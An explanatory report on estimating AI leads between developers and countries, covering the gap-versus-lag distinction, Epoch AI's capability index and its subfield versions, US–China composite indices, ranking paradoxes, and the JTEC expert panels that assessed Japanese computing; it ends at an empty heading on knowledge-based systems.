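# Estimating who leads in AI, by subfield, from outside ratings

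## What it means to be ahead in AI

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one developer or country is ahead of another in a specific ability on a given date. A lag is how far the other is behind. Governments estimate leads when weighing export controls or research budgets, companies do so when planning products, and researchers do so when studying competition between laboratories or between the United States and China. Most attention now goes to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Governments were already estimating leads in semiconductors and machine tools decades ago.

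Answers about who is ahead often use two kinds of evidence, outside ratings and benchmarks. An outside rating is a judgement of a developer's or country's work by people who do not belong to it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems. Either can be used in a technology assessment. As Seki (1992) points out in *What Can We Learn from Technology Assessment?*, that term usually refers to a study of what a technology does to the economy, society, the environment or human health. Seki used it to mean an international comparison of technical ability, which is the only one of the two meanings relevant to who is ahead.

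### Research, systems and use

A lead in AI can be in research strength, in the ability of finished systems, or in how people use those systems in the economy and the military. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020) concluded that no one formula can determine who is winning. It found that the United States was stronger in top talent and basic research, while China excelled in commercial applications. Those findings date from January 2020 and are no guide to who leads now, but the distinction between research, systems and use still holds.

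Research strength covers new methods, trained researchers and the capacity to produce more of both. Of the three, it matters most for the future and is the hardest to keep from others. Seki called basic research "common property" for all nations and thought it helped the later stages of development mainly by supplying well-trained people. Imbrie and colleagues similarly argued that, in a fairly open field, a better AI algorithm was unlikely to give either country a lasting advantage. That argument weakens as laboratories stop publishing their methods.

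The ability of a finished system is what it can do when run. This is the easiest of the three to measure, because anyone with access to two models can give both the same tasks, but it is a poor guide to the other two. Seki warned that a product may be superior only because of where a country chose to put its money and people, since a marginal gain in performance can cost a great deal. A developer may therefore have the best model because it spent more than its rivals, rather than because it had better ideas.

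Leading in the use of AI is also distinct. Seki argued that high technology brings a nation little benefit unless the industries with large output apply it. Imbrie and colleagues made a similar point about the military. They credited the United States with sensors of wider reach and greater precision than those of its near-peer competitors, but observed that the armed forces kept much of the resulting data in separate stores, poorly integrated or in an unusable form. A model can also be used outside the country that built it. Anyone can download and test the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a factory in Ohio can run a Chinese one. The model's ability then counts towards China's standing in systems, and the factory's output towards America's standing in use.

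Older assessments also pointed to different leaders depending on the measure. For a 1988 white paper, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry compared Japan with the United States across 40 products and technologies. Seki reports that Japan was ahead in the reliability of many products and in the capacity to improve them, while the United States was strong in basic research and originality, so either government could have used the survey to claim a lead.

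### Companies and countries

Developers are easier to compare than countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba release models under their own names, so a model's score can be attributed to a specific company. A country's score on a given date is usually the best score among the developers that the analyst has assigned to it. A national lead can therefore rest on one company, and it can depend on how the analyst assigned developers to countries.

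Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country because it has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Imbrie and colleagues cited DeepMind's work as an example of advances by "U.S.-owned companies". Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI progress, found that the United States had developed every frontier model since 2023. But the data behind that finding listed Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and the United Kingdom. In a later data set on open-weight models, Epoch AI listed the company's models under the United States alone.

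Whether Google DeepMind counts as British affects which country leads, but only for short periods. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models in turn set the record on Epoch AI's index of general capability: ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. If Google DeepMind counts as British, then by Epoch AI's release dates Britain led for 39 days in 2025, from 31 March to 16 April and again from 18 November to 11 December.

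No single rule for assigning a laboratory to a country suits every purpose. Seki, writing when Japanese and American firms were opening laboratories in each other's countries, proposed counting a foreign-owned laboratory towards the host country if the aim is to learn whether that country offers good conditions for research. A government worried about which countries could withhold models from others would look instead at who owns the company and whose laws bind it. Even then, a good deal of the work credited to a country is foreign. Firms license and buy technology abroad and form partnerships with their competitors, which led Seki to doubt that "national technological capabilities" had a clear definition. Imbrie and colleagues noted in 2020 that American chip companies relied on factories in Taiwan, and that most AI training ran on processors from the American company Nvidia, while training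 on Chinese chips was still rare.

### Performance gap and time lag

Even when the parties and the measure are fixed, there are two ways to express the distance between a leader and a follower. The performance gap is the difference between their scores on the same date. The time lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

If F(t) is the leader's score at time t and R(t) is the follower's, the performance gap is G = F(t) − R(t). The time lag τ is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score, so F(t − τ) = R(t). If the leader has gained a steady g points a year over that period, then F(t − τ) = F(t) − gτ. Setting this equal to R(t) gives τ = G/g, so the time lag is the performance gap divided by the leader's yearly gain.

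A time lag doesn't predict when the follower will catch up, because that formula leaves out the follower's speed. If the follower gains r points a year and both keep their pace, the follower catches up in G/(r − g) years, and only if r is larger than g. With a gap of 5 points, a leader gaining 14 points a year and a follower gaining 16, the time lag is a little over four months, but the follower needs two and a half years to catch up.

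The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an example of a composite index, a single score that weights and combines several measures, in this case the results of many benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general score to the result it should get on that benchmark. The benchmark separates models well on the steep part of the curve, but barely separates them near 0% and 100%, where the curve is flat. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models that took overlapping sets of tests, so models from different years can be compared. It fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is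 the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time.

At about 15 points a year, a 5-point gap equals four months of progress. The conversion depends on the period, because the frontier sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, dates the change to 8 April 2024, when the best-fitting trend goes from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. A newer Epoch AI analysis, with data of 1 September 2026, separates models by type instead. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have raised the frontier by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the frontier of models without reasoning training.

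| Leader's progress on the ECI | Points a year | Time lag for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8.3 | 7.2 months |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 3.9 months |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 10 months |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 4.3 months |

These rates are estimates too. Epoch's 90% interval for the pace after April 2024 is 13 to 18 points a year, so a 5-point gap equals 3.3 to 4.6 months of progress. For the earlier pace, the interval is 6 to 11 points a year, so the same gap equals 5.5 to 10 months. The pace also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2 that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, though Epoch cautions that this measure had only about a year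 of earlier data for comparison. Converting a gap on one measure into months therefore means dividing it by the leader's rate of gain on that same measure.

Because the leader's pace changes, gap and lag can move in opposite directions. At the leader's pace before April 2024, a follower 5 points behind had a lag of 7.2 months. If the gap then grew to 8 points while the leader moved at 15.5 points a year, the lag would fall to 6.2 months. Two commentators could both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the follower was catching up, if one used the gap and the other used the lag.

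### Reading a lag from real releases

Developers release models weeks or months apart, so the leader's best score rises in steps and almost never exactly equals the follower's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag. Using the release date of the nearest frontier model above the follower's score understates the lag, and using the nearest one below overstates it. The writer prefers the third method, which is to fit a line through the frontier models' scores and use the date when the line reaches the follower's score.

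Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the frontier, depending on how the lag is measured. In Epoch AI's data it scored 157.3, which was 5.2 points below the leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. The first frontier model to score higher than Kimi K3 came out on 5 March, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. Dividing the gap by 14 points a year gives the same figure. The lag is 5.3 months if measured from the last frontier model to score lower, released on 5 February, and 5.1 months if measured from around 10 February, when Epoch's fitted line crossed 157.3.

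The uncertainty in the score is larger than any of these differences. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The first method gives a lag of 7.1 months at the low end and 2.8 months at the high end, even if we treat the leader's scores as exact.

The size of a lead also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI, measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones, counted an open model as level with an earlier closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. By this lenient test, the average lag for January to May 2026 was four months. Requiring a strictly higher central score raised it to six. All such figures cover only released models. Epoch notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable systems, so their real lead may be longer than the measured one.

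An analyst must also decide which model represents a developer. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.7, and its GPT-5.5 Instant, released twelve days later, scored 143.6. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, also released in April, scored 151.0, about 11 points below OpenAI's best model and about 7 above GPT-5.5 Instant. Seki had faced the same problem with cars, asking whether an assessor should compare the highest-performing products or the best-selling ones, and held that only a clear statement of the assessment's purpose could settle it.

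A lead of a point or two on Epoch AI's index is too small to rely on, because Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive and a close ranking can reverse. In the data to December 2025, Epoch scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1.

A lead on the index, however large, is a lead in general capability only. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. A developer could have the world's best system for one subfield (a part of AI that assessors rate separately, such as mathematics or robotics) and still trail on the combined score.

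## Whether to compare AI capability by subfield

A comparison of AI developers or countries can use one overall score or a separate score for each subfield, and the two approaches can identify different leaders. An overall score uses all the evidence and works well if models that are good at one kind of task are also good at the others. Separate scores are more informative if developers have different strengths, but each is based on less evidence.

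### The case for one overall number

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

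A single underlying ability could produce this pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated one with the method behind the ECI. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ is the index's S-shaped curve, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4o, with an estimated capability of 1.77, should score 30%, and GPT-5 at its high setting, with 2.65, should score 71%.

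Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

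One number per model predicted benchmark scores well. The average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The number also predicted METR's time horizons, which were not used to estimate it. Ho and colleagues related capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models in METR's data, then tested the relation on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test.

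This is a strong argument for using a single score to measure how far apart the leading laboratories are. The top ten models in the study, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, were within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so that gap represents about four months of progress.

### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for what remains after the general factor. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it behaves like a general ability.

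The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with components from randomly generated data, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and at operating a computer, and low if they were good at vision or the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google DeepMind's Gemini models did better.

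The estimate that a general factor explains half the variance may be too high. To run the analysis, Epoch had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on others, which is part of what the analysis is meant to test.

A more serious problem is that the correlations come from models of very different ages. Epoch warns that METR's data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Someone asking who leads is comparing models that are close together. Suppose that a benchmark score consists of general ability plus a part specific to that benchmark. If V is the variance of general ability among the models and S is the variance of the specific part, the correlation between two benchmarks is

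r = V/(V + S)

If we treat Epoch's 0.73 as an ordinary correlation, the variance in specific abilities (S) is 0.37 times the variance in general ability (V). If we then keep only the frontier models and assume their general abilities are spread a fifth as widely, V falls to a twenty-fifth of its former value, S stays the same, and the correlation drops to about 0.10. That narrowing is realistic, because Ho and colleagues' top ten models spanned 0.2 units, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. So a general factor can explain most of the progress since 2019 and still do little to predict which of two current frontier models is better at coding.

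The reason the general factor exists is also unclear. Epoch describes a "deep" world, in which one ability determines performance on all tasks, so a developer that raises it improves at everything. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch takes Claude's results as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

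A developer's overall lead should carry over to an untested subfield in the deep world, but in the contingent world a rival could be ahead there simply because it paid for the right training data.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026

Scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 show that the leader can change with the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Another version of the index gave them 167 and 165. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on the software engineering version.

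Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates these subfield scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and estimating the model's capability again, using only its results in the subfield. If a model has a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, it does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The method can show that a model is unusually strong in a subfield, but not whether mathematics is advancing faster than coding, because it scales every subfield to the pace of the general index.

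OpenAI's results include a larger reversal. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, OpenAI reported 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Fable 5.1, both with tools. This result deserves more trust than OpenAI's favourable claims, because a developer has little reason to publish a rival's win unless it is real. OpenAI claimed the state of the art in software engineering, among other fields, when it announced the model in *GPT-6 Astra*, but Lee's figures do not support that.

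The leader can also differ between tests within a subfield. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found Astra in the lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, even though Fable 5.1 led on Epoch's software engineering index. In a test based on office projects lasting several weeks, Astra's analysis was better than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which still led all models on presentation quality. Astra was five points behind Fable 5.1 on the company's overall index, so the two overall indices also had different leaders.

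None of these standings lasted long. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174.

### How weights choose the winner

To get one score from several subfields, someone has to decide how much each subfield counts. The invented scores below show how much the result can depend on that decision.

| Developer | Mathematics | Coding | Robotics | Equal weights | Half the weight on mathematics | Half on coding | Half on robotics |
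|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 | **72.5** | 67.5 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 | **72.5** | 67.5 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 67.5 | 70 | **72.5** |

With equal weights, the three developers tie. If one subfield gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, the developer that is best in that subfield ranks first, even though the scores are the same.

A statistical fit has the same problem. Ho and colleagues point out that their method would in effect count a benchmark twice if someone split it into two halves of similar difficulty. An index with many mathematics benchmarks therefore gives mathematics more weight, even if nobody chose to.

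An analyst could ignore the scores and let each subfield vote. But in the table, A beats B in two of the three subfields, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so the majority vote goes round in a circle. Voting theorists have known of such cycles since the eighteenth century. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the difficulty is general. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

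- If every voter ranks A above B, the result ranks A above B.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter decides the result alone.

Rankings of AI models often break the second condition. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a third developer releases model C, which comes last on the three tasks A won and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C is not first on any task.

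*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies this theory to AI by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. It found that the more the order of the models varied across a benchmark's tasks, the more the combined ranking shifted after trivial changes. An overall ranking is thus least reliable when subfields differ most, which is also when a reader would most want separate rankings.

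Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so an index can avoid it by using the size of the scores. But then the scores need a common scale, and the choice of scale can reintroduce the same problem.

### Two indices of the United States and China

A country's score in a composite index depends heavily on what the index includes. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) gave the United States 70.06 points and China 40.17, using data for 2023. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gave the United States 68.1 and China 59.4. China had 57% of the American score in the first index and 87% in the second. The two indices measure different things, so this difference doesn't show that China closed most of the gap in two years.

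Fattorini and colleagues, at Stanford University, built an index of AI activity in 36 countries from 42 indicators, including publications, patents, private investment, hiring, degree programmes taught in English, laws passed, social media posts and internet speed. None measured what a model can do, although some counted how many notable models a country had produced. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights for the indicators, and the index used the median.

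The American lead in this index depends on counting totals. Per capita, Luxembourg came first with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. The per-capita ranking reasonably measures how active a country is for its size, but it doesn't show that Luxembourg has the best AI models.

The scale also makes each country's score depend on the other countries' results. On each indicator, the Stanford team gave 0 to the lowest country and 100 to the highest and placed the rest in between. American private investment in AI was $67.22 billion in 2023 and China's was $7.76 billion. If the lowest country had almost none, China would score about 12 on that indicator. If American investment had been twice as large and China's the same, China would have scored about 6. Li and Yin avoided this by using upper and lower limits fixed in advance, though someone still has to choose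 those limits.

Li and Yin's index has seven parts, and their published points make it possible to see what produces the gap.

| Part of Li and Yin's index | Maximum points | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 9.98 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.03 | 8.72 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.15 | 6.91 |
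| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Policy and governance accounts for 3.6 of the 8.7 points between the United States and China, about two fifths of the gap, but it doesn't measure the ability of AI systems. Technical performance is the most relevant part for comparing ability, and it shows a wider gap than the total does, with the United States at 86% of the maximum and China at 67%. However, the evidence Li and Yin discuss for technical performance includes the number of notable models from each country, which measures output rather than ability.

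The weights could also reverse the result. Li and Yin gave social impact, which covers how widely people use AI, a weight of 10%. If that weight were 31%, and the others were reduced in proportion, the two countries would tie. A weight of 31% would be high for an index of technical ability but reasonable for an index of use. If an analyst reports the parts separately, readers can choose the weights themselves.

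### When two measures of one ability disagree

Even within a subfield, two measures of the same ability can show opposite trends. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose spending on computing grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms make the computing power available to both grow exponentially, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

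Fogelson and colleagues proved that if a measure has an upper limit, the performance gap between leader and follower eventually shrinks to zero. On a benchmark marked from 0% to 100%, for example, the leader runs out of room to improve and the follower catches up. If a measure has no limit, the gap can keep growing. This happens when performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, as Ho and colleagues' capability score appears to. If performance rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, the gap settles at a constant size. For well-behaved measures without a limit, the gap closes only if performance rises more slowly than that.

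The same model can be on either kind of measure. Suppose that a long task consists of many steps and fails if any step fails. If each step has an error rate ε, the number of steps n that a model can complete half the time is

n = log(0.5)/log(1 − ε)

For small ε, n is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate therefore doubles n, the task length, even when the error rate is already too low for anyone to notice the change in accuracy. In the next table, both developers start with an error rate of 10%. The leader halves its rate every year and the follower every two years.

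| Years since the start | Accuracy per step, leader and follower | Gap in accuracy | Steps completed half the time, leader and follower | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.5% and 95.0% | 2.5 points | 27 and 14 | 1 year |
| 4 | 99.4% and 97.5% | 1.9 points | 111 and 27 | 2 years |
| 6 | 99.8% and 98.8% | 1.1 points | 443 and 55 | 3 years |
| 8 | 99.96% and 99.4% | 0.6 points | 1,774 and 111 | 4 years |

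The follower is catching up in accuracy after the second year, but it keeps falling further behind in the length of task it can complete. The right measure depends on how the AI is used. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so the follower's model soon becomes good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest tasks possible, and so always benefits from the leader's model.

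The time lag is the same on both measures because converting accuracy into task length does not change the date when the leader reached the follower's present level. This is a good reason to report the time lag along with the performance gap. In this example, the lag grows by six months a year even as the accuracies converge.

The mathematics applies to the long run under assumed growth rates, and Fogelson and colleagues present their numerical examples as stylised estimates, not forecasts. On a measure with a limit, the gap can widen for years before it narrows. If the leader keeps its algorithms secret, a follower may learn less from it than assumed in the theory. Where only first place counts, as in a contract that goes to the best model, a tiny gap can be worth as much as a large one.

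### The cost of splitting

Scoring each subfield separately leaves less evidence for each score. If the errors in different benchmarks are independent, the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of benchmarks, so dividing 36 benchmarks into six subfields of six makes the error in each subfield score about 2.4 times the error in the overall score. Epoch requires at least four benchmarks for a general score but only two for a subfield score. The general index had so few cyber benchmarks that Epoch added 34 before it could calculate a cyber version.

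Dividing AI into subfields also leaves fewer informed raters for each one. If a survey reaches 60 experts and each knows two of ten subfields well, an average subfield has 12 informed raters. The organizers can either accept the smaller number or let experts rate subfields they know little about, which brings in opinions based on general reputation. If those experts all rely on the same reputation, their ratings add little information about the subfield.

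A short list of tests is also easier to train for. Epoch AI cautions that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. One inflated result is half the evidence in a subfield score based on two benchmarks, but a much smaller share in a general index that combines many.

Comparing developers by subfield also produces leads by chance. If two developers were equal in ten subfields and an analyst tested each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false lead would be about 40%. Both developers could then search the results for a subfield to advertise. Choosing the subfields before looking at the scores helps, although the analyst may still pick some that later lose importance.

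### When a split is worth making

A split is worth making if the gap in a subfield differs from the overall gap by more than the extra noise. Let s be the standard error of the overall gap, s_k the standard error of the gap in subfield k, and d the true difference between the two gaps. Using the overall gap as an estimate for the subfield gives an expected squared error of d² + s². Using the subfield's own score gives s_k². The subfield score is more accurate if

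d² > s_k² − s²

If the K subfields are the same size and their errors are independent, s_k² is K times s², so d has to exceed s√(K − 1). With ten subfields, d has to be more than three times the standard error of the overall gap. If that standard error were 2 points on the ECI, a typical subfield would have to differ from the overall gap by more than 6 points, or about five months of frontier progress at 14 points a year.

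For Astra and Fable 5.1, the software score is probably a better guide to software engineering than the overall score, but not by much. Epoch's 90% interval for Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 5 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5 points for one model and 2.1 for the gap between two. If the same precision applies to Astra and Fable 5.1, and a third of the relevant benchmarks are about software engineering, the standard error of the software gap is about 3.7 points. The software score is then the better guide if d, the true difference between the software gap and the overall gap, exceeds 3 points. Astra was 2 points ahead overall and 3 behind in software engineering, a measured difference of 5, though some of that is noise. Even so, with a standard error of 3.7 points, a 3-point deficit does not establish that Anthropic was ahead in software engineering.

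The test also applies only if somebody needs the answer for that subfield. A company choosing a coding assistant has little use for a model's record in mathematics. A government worried about attacks on its networks needs an estimate for cyber operations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* provides one by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. For a general question, such as whether a country's laboratories are keeping up with the frontier, the overall score is usually better because it draws on the most data and doesn't depend on any one skill.

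## Expert panels that visited the rival's laboratories

A government can compare countries by subfield without benchmarks by sending specialists to look at the rival's work. The United States began doing this in Japan in 1984, through a programme later known as the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC). Panels of American experts toured Japanese laboratories, compared what they saw with American work and published their ratings. Several panels covered parts of AI, including machine translation and expert systems.

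George Gamota, the physicist who founded the programme, recalls in *Technology Assessment in the U.S.-Japan Context* how little officials knew about foreign technology when he oversaw research at the Department of Defense. After a president agreed to technical cooperation with a country, the White House science office would ask every agency what it knew about that country. Officials answered on the spot, sometimes from memory, and forgot the matter until the next request. In late 1982 Gamota interested the Department of Commerce in a more systematic approach. Nearly half of the plan's supporters had left by the time it was ready to start, but the White House office and the National Science Foundation (NSF) kept it going. Within eight years the programme had produced more than 22 studies.

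*JTEC Panel Report on Machine Translation In Japan* (Carbonell, Rich and colleagues, 1992) includes a foreword in which Paul Herer of the NSF explained why the work needed experts. Most public studies of foreign research, he wrote, measured inputs such as spending, staff and facilities, but judging the quality of the output took subjective analysis by people who knew the field. The same objection applies to Fattorini and colleagues' index, in which private investment raises a country's score regardless of how its laboratories use the money.

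### How a panel worked

The agencies that wanted a study chose which technology it would cover and helped pay for the study. The NSF then selected about six American specialists from industry, universities and government. Each gave about a month of part-time work over a year, starting by reading the literature. The panel spent at least a week in Japan visiting laboratories and meeting researchers. After returning, it presented its preliminary findings at a one-day workshop, where invited participants criticised them. Journalists and representatives of the host country could attend.

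Each specialist wrote and signed part of the report. Gamota contrasted this with panels that meet in Washington for a day or two and leave a staff member to write the summary. He thought the Washington method might be adequate for topics the panellists knew first-hand, but could be dangerous for anything else. Signing a chapter put the writer's reputation at stake. But because the specialists divided the writing, a rating could rest on one person's judgement, even on a panel of six. In the machine translation report, nine of the ten chapters have a single author.

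The panel also sent its draft to the Japanese hosts for correction. According to Gamota, JTEC had learned early on that this was the best way to ensure accuracy. He thought it made both the author and the reviewer more careful, because each knew the other would scrutinise the work, though some people might object that it compromised the assessment. If the two could not agree, the author's statement stayed in the text and the reviewer's comments went into a footnote.

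Host review should catch factual mistakes, such as a wrong account of how a system works. It is less likely to catch an overestimate, because a company has much less reason to dispute a rating that is too high than one that is too low. Herer noted that the Japanese had used JTEC reports as independent evidence of the quality of their research. The footnotes would record a host's complaints, but they would not show where a panel had overrated the host.

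Finally, the chair of each panel charted Japan's current capability and its rate of change. Critics called this kind of reporting simplistic. Gamota conceded that people could misinterpret or misuse a chart, but answered that it forced specialists to summarise their conclusions in a form the public could understand. He argued that nobody in a "headline-driven society" would heed their advice otherwise. This defended the charts' usefulness but did not answer the critics' complaint about what the charts left out.

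### Advanced computing, November 1989

One panel spent a week in Japan in November 1989 assessing advanced computing. It divided the subject into six areas, and JTEC summarised the findings for each.

| Area | Who was ahead | Japan's direction relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic components | Japan ahead or level | Probably gaining |
| Data storage | Japan ahead or level | Probably gaining |
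| Supercomputers and scientific calculation | Japan ahead or level | Probably gaining |
| Computer architecture | United States clearly ahead | Gaining |
| Software | United States clearly ahead | Gaining |
| Human interfaces | United States clearly ahead | Not gaining |

The panel also considered Japan ahead or level in multimedia hardware. The first three rows include the word "probably" because JTEC's summary is ambiguous. It lists the areas where each country was strong, ending with the American ones, and adds that Japan was gaining in "all but one of those areas", which could mean all six areas or only the last three. Gains in hardware would fit the panel's forecast that Japan would come to dominate that area unless the United States took new initiatives.

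Japan was at least level in most of the hardware and behind in software, so an overall rating for computing would have depended on how much weight each area was given. Even the separate ratings are imprecise, since "ahead or level" doesn't distinguish a Japanese lead from parity, and "clearly ahead" could mean a lead of one year or five.

The direction of change is hard to use without its speed because, as with gains on the ECI, a follower may be gaining too slowly to catch up within any period that matters. For example, Gamota reported that Japan still trailed the United States in software after JTEC teams had followed the field for seven years, during which Japan invested heavily and built "software factories".

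A panel that visits once also has little evidence about how fast a field is progressing. It can ask researchers what they had achieved a few years earlier, but it did not see that work. JTEC's earlier assessment of advanced computing, in 1987, was a poor baseline because it dealt almost entirely with the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme for a new type of computer. The two studies covered such different ground that a change in ratings between them would not have measured progress. Gamota listed the difficulty of repeating studies among JTEC's weaknesses and blamed the way it raised money. The staff wanted to follow up many technologies for which no sponsor came forward.

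Some panels quantified the lead. According to JTEC, members of the panel on electronic manufacturing and packaging believed that Japanese companies could be ahead of American ones "by as much as a decade" in some process technologies. A lead given in years is more informative than "ahead", but this figure is an upper limit for an unspecified part of the field, not an estimate for electronics manufacturing as a whole.

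Gamota combined the findings of many JTEC reports in a larger table, which split each technology further. These are some of the rows closest to computing and AI:

| Technology | Japan strong | Japan competitive | Japan weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | Memory chips | Logic chips | Microprocessors |
| Computers | Laptop components | Supercomputers, hardware | Workstations, personal computers |
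| Software | Software factories | Software engineering | Research and development, products |
| Machine translation | Products | Research and development | European languages |
| Robotics | Products | Systems | None listed |

In three of these five rows, Japan was strong in one type of device or activity and weak in another. An expert who rated "microelectronics" as a whole would have had to average memory chips with microprocessors, and two experts could have disagreed just because they had different chips in mind. The machine translation row separates finished products from research, and Japan did better in products. Gamota concluded the same from the reports in general, calling products Japan's most important strength and describing its basic research as weak in many areas.

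JTEC's studies appeared over several years, so ratings side by side in Gamota's table may describe different dates. To find the Japanese position in a given year, a reader has to check the individual report for each technology.

Gamota wanted panellists to stay within their expertise and leave policy recommendations to the government, because they might lack experience of wider political and economic questions or have strong biases about them. The computing panel's forecast still came close to a recommendation. This was hard to avoid because one of JTEC's purposes, according to its own summary of the programme, was to draw conclusions about American competitiveness over the next 10 to 15 years. Technical knowledge helps people judge a computer, but a forecast that long also depends on prices, investment and customer demand.

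### Knowledge-based systems, March 1992

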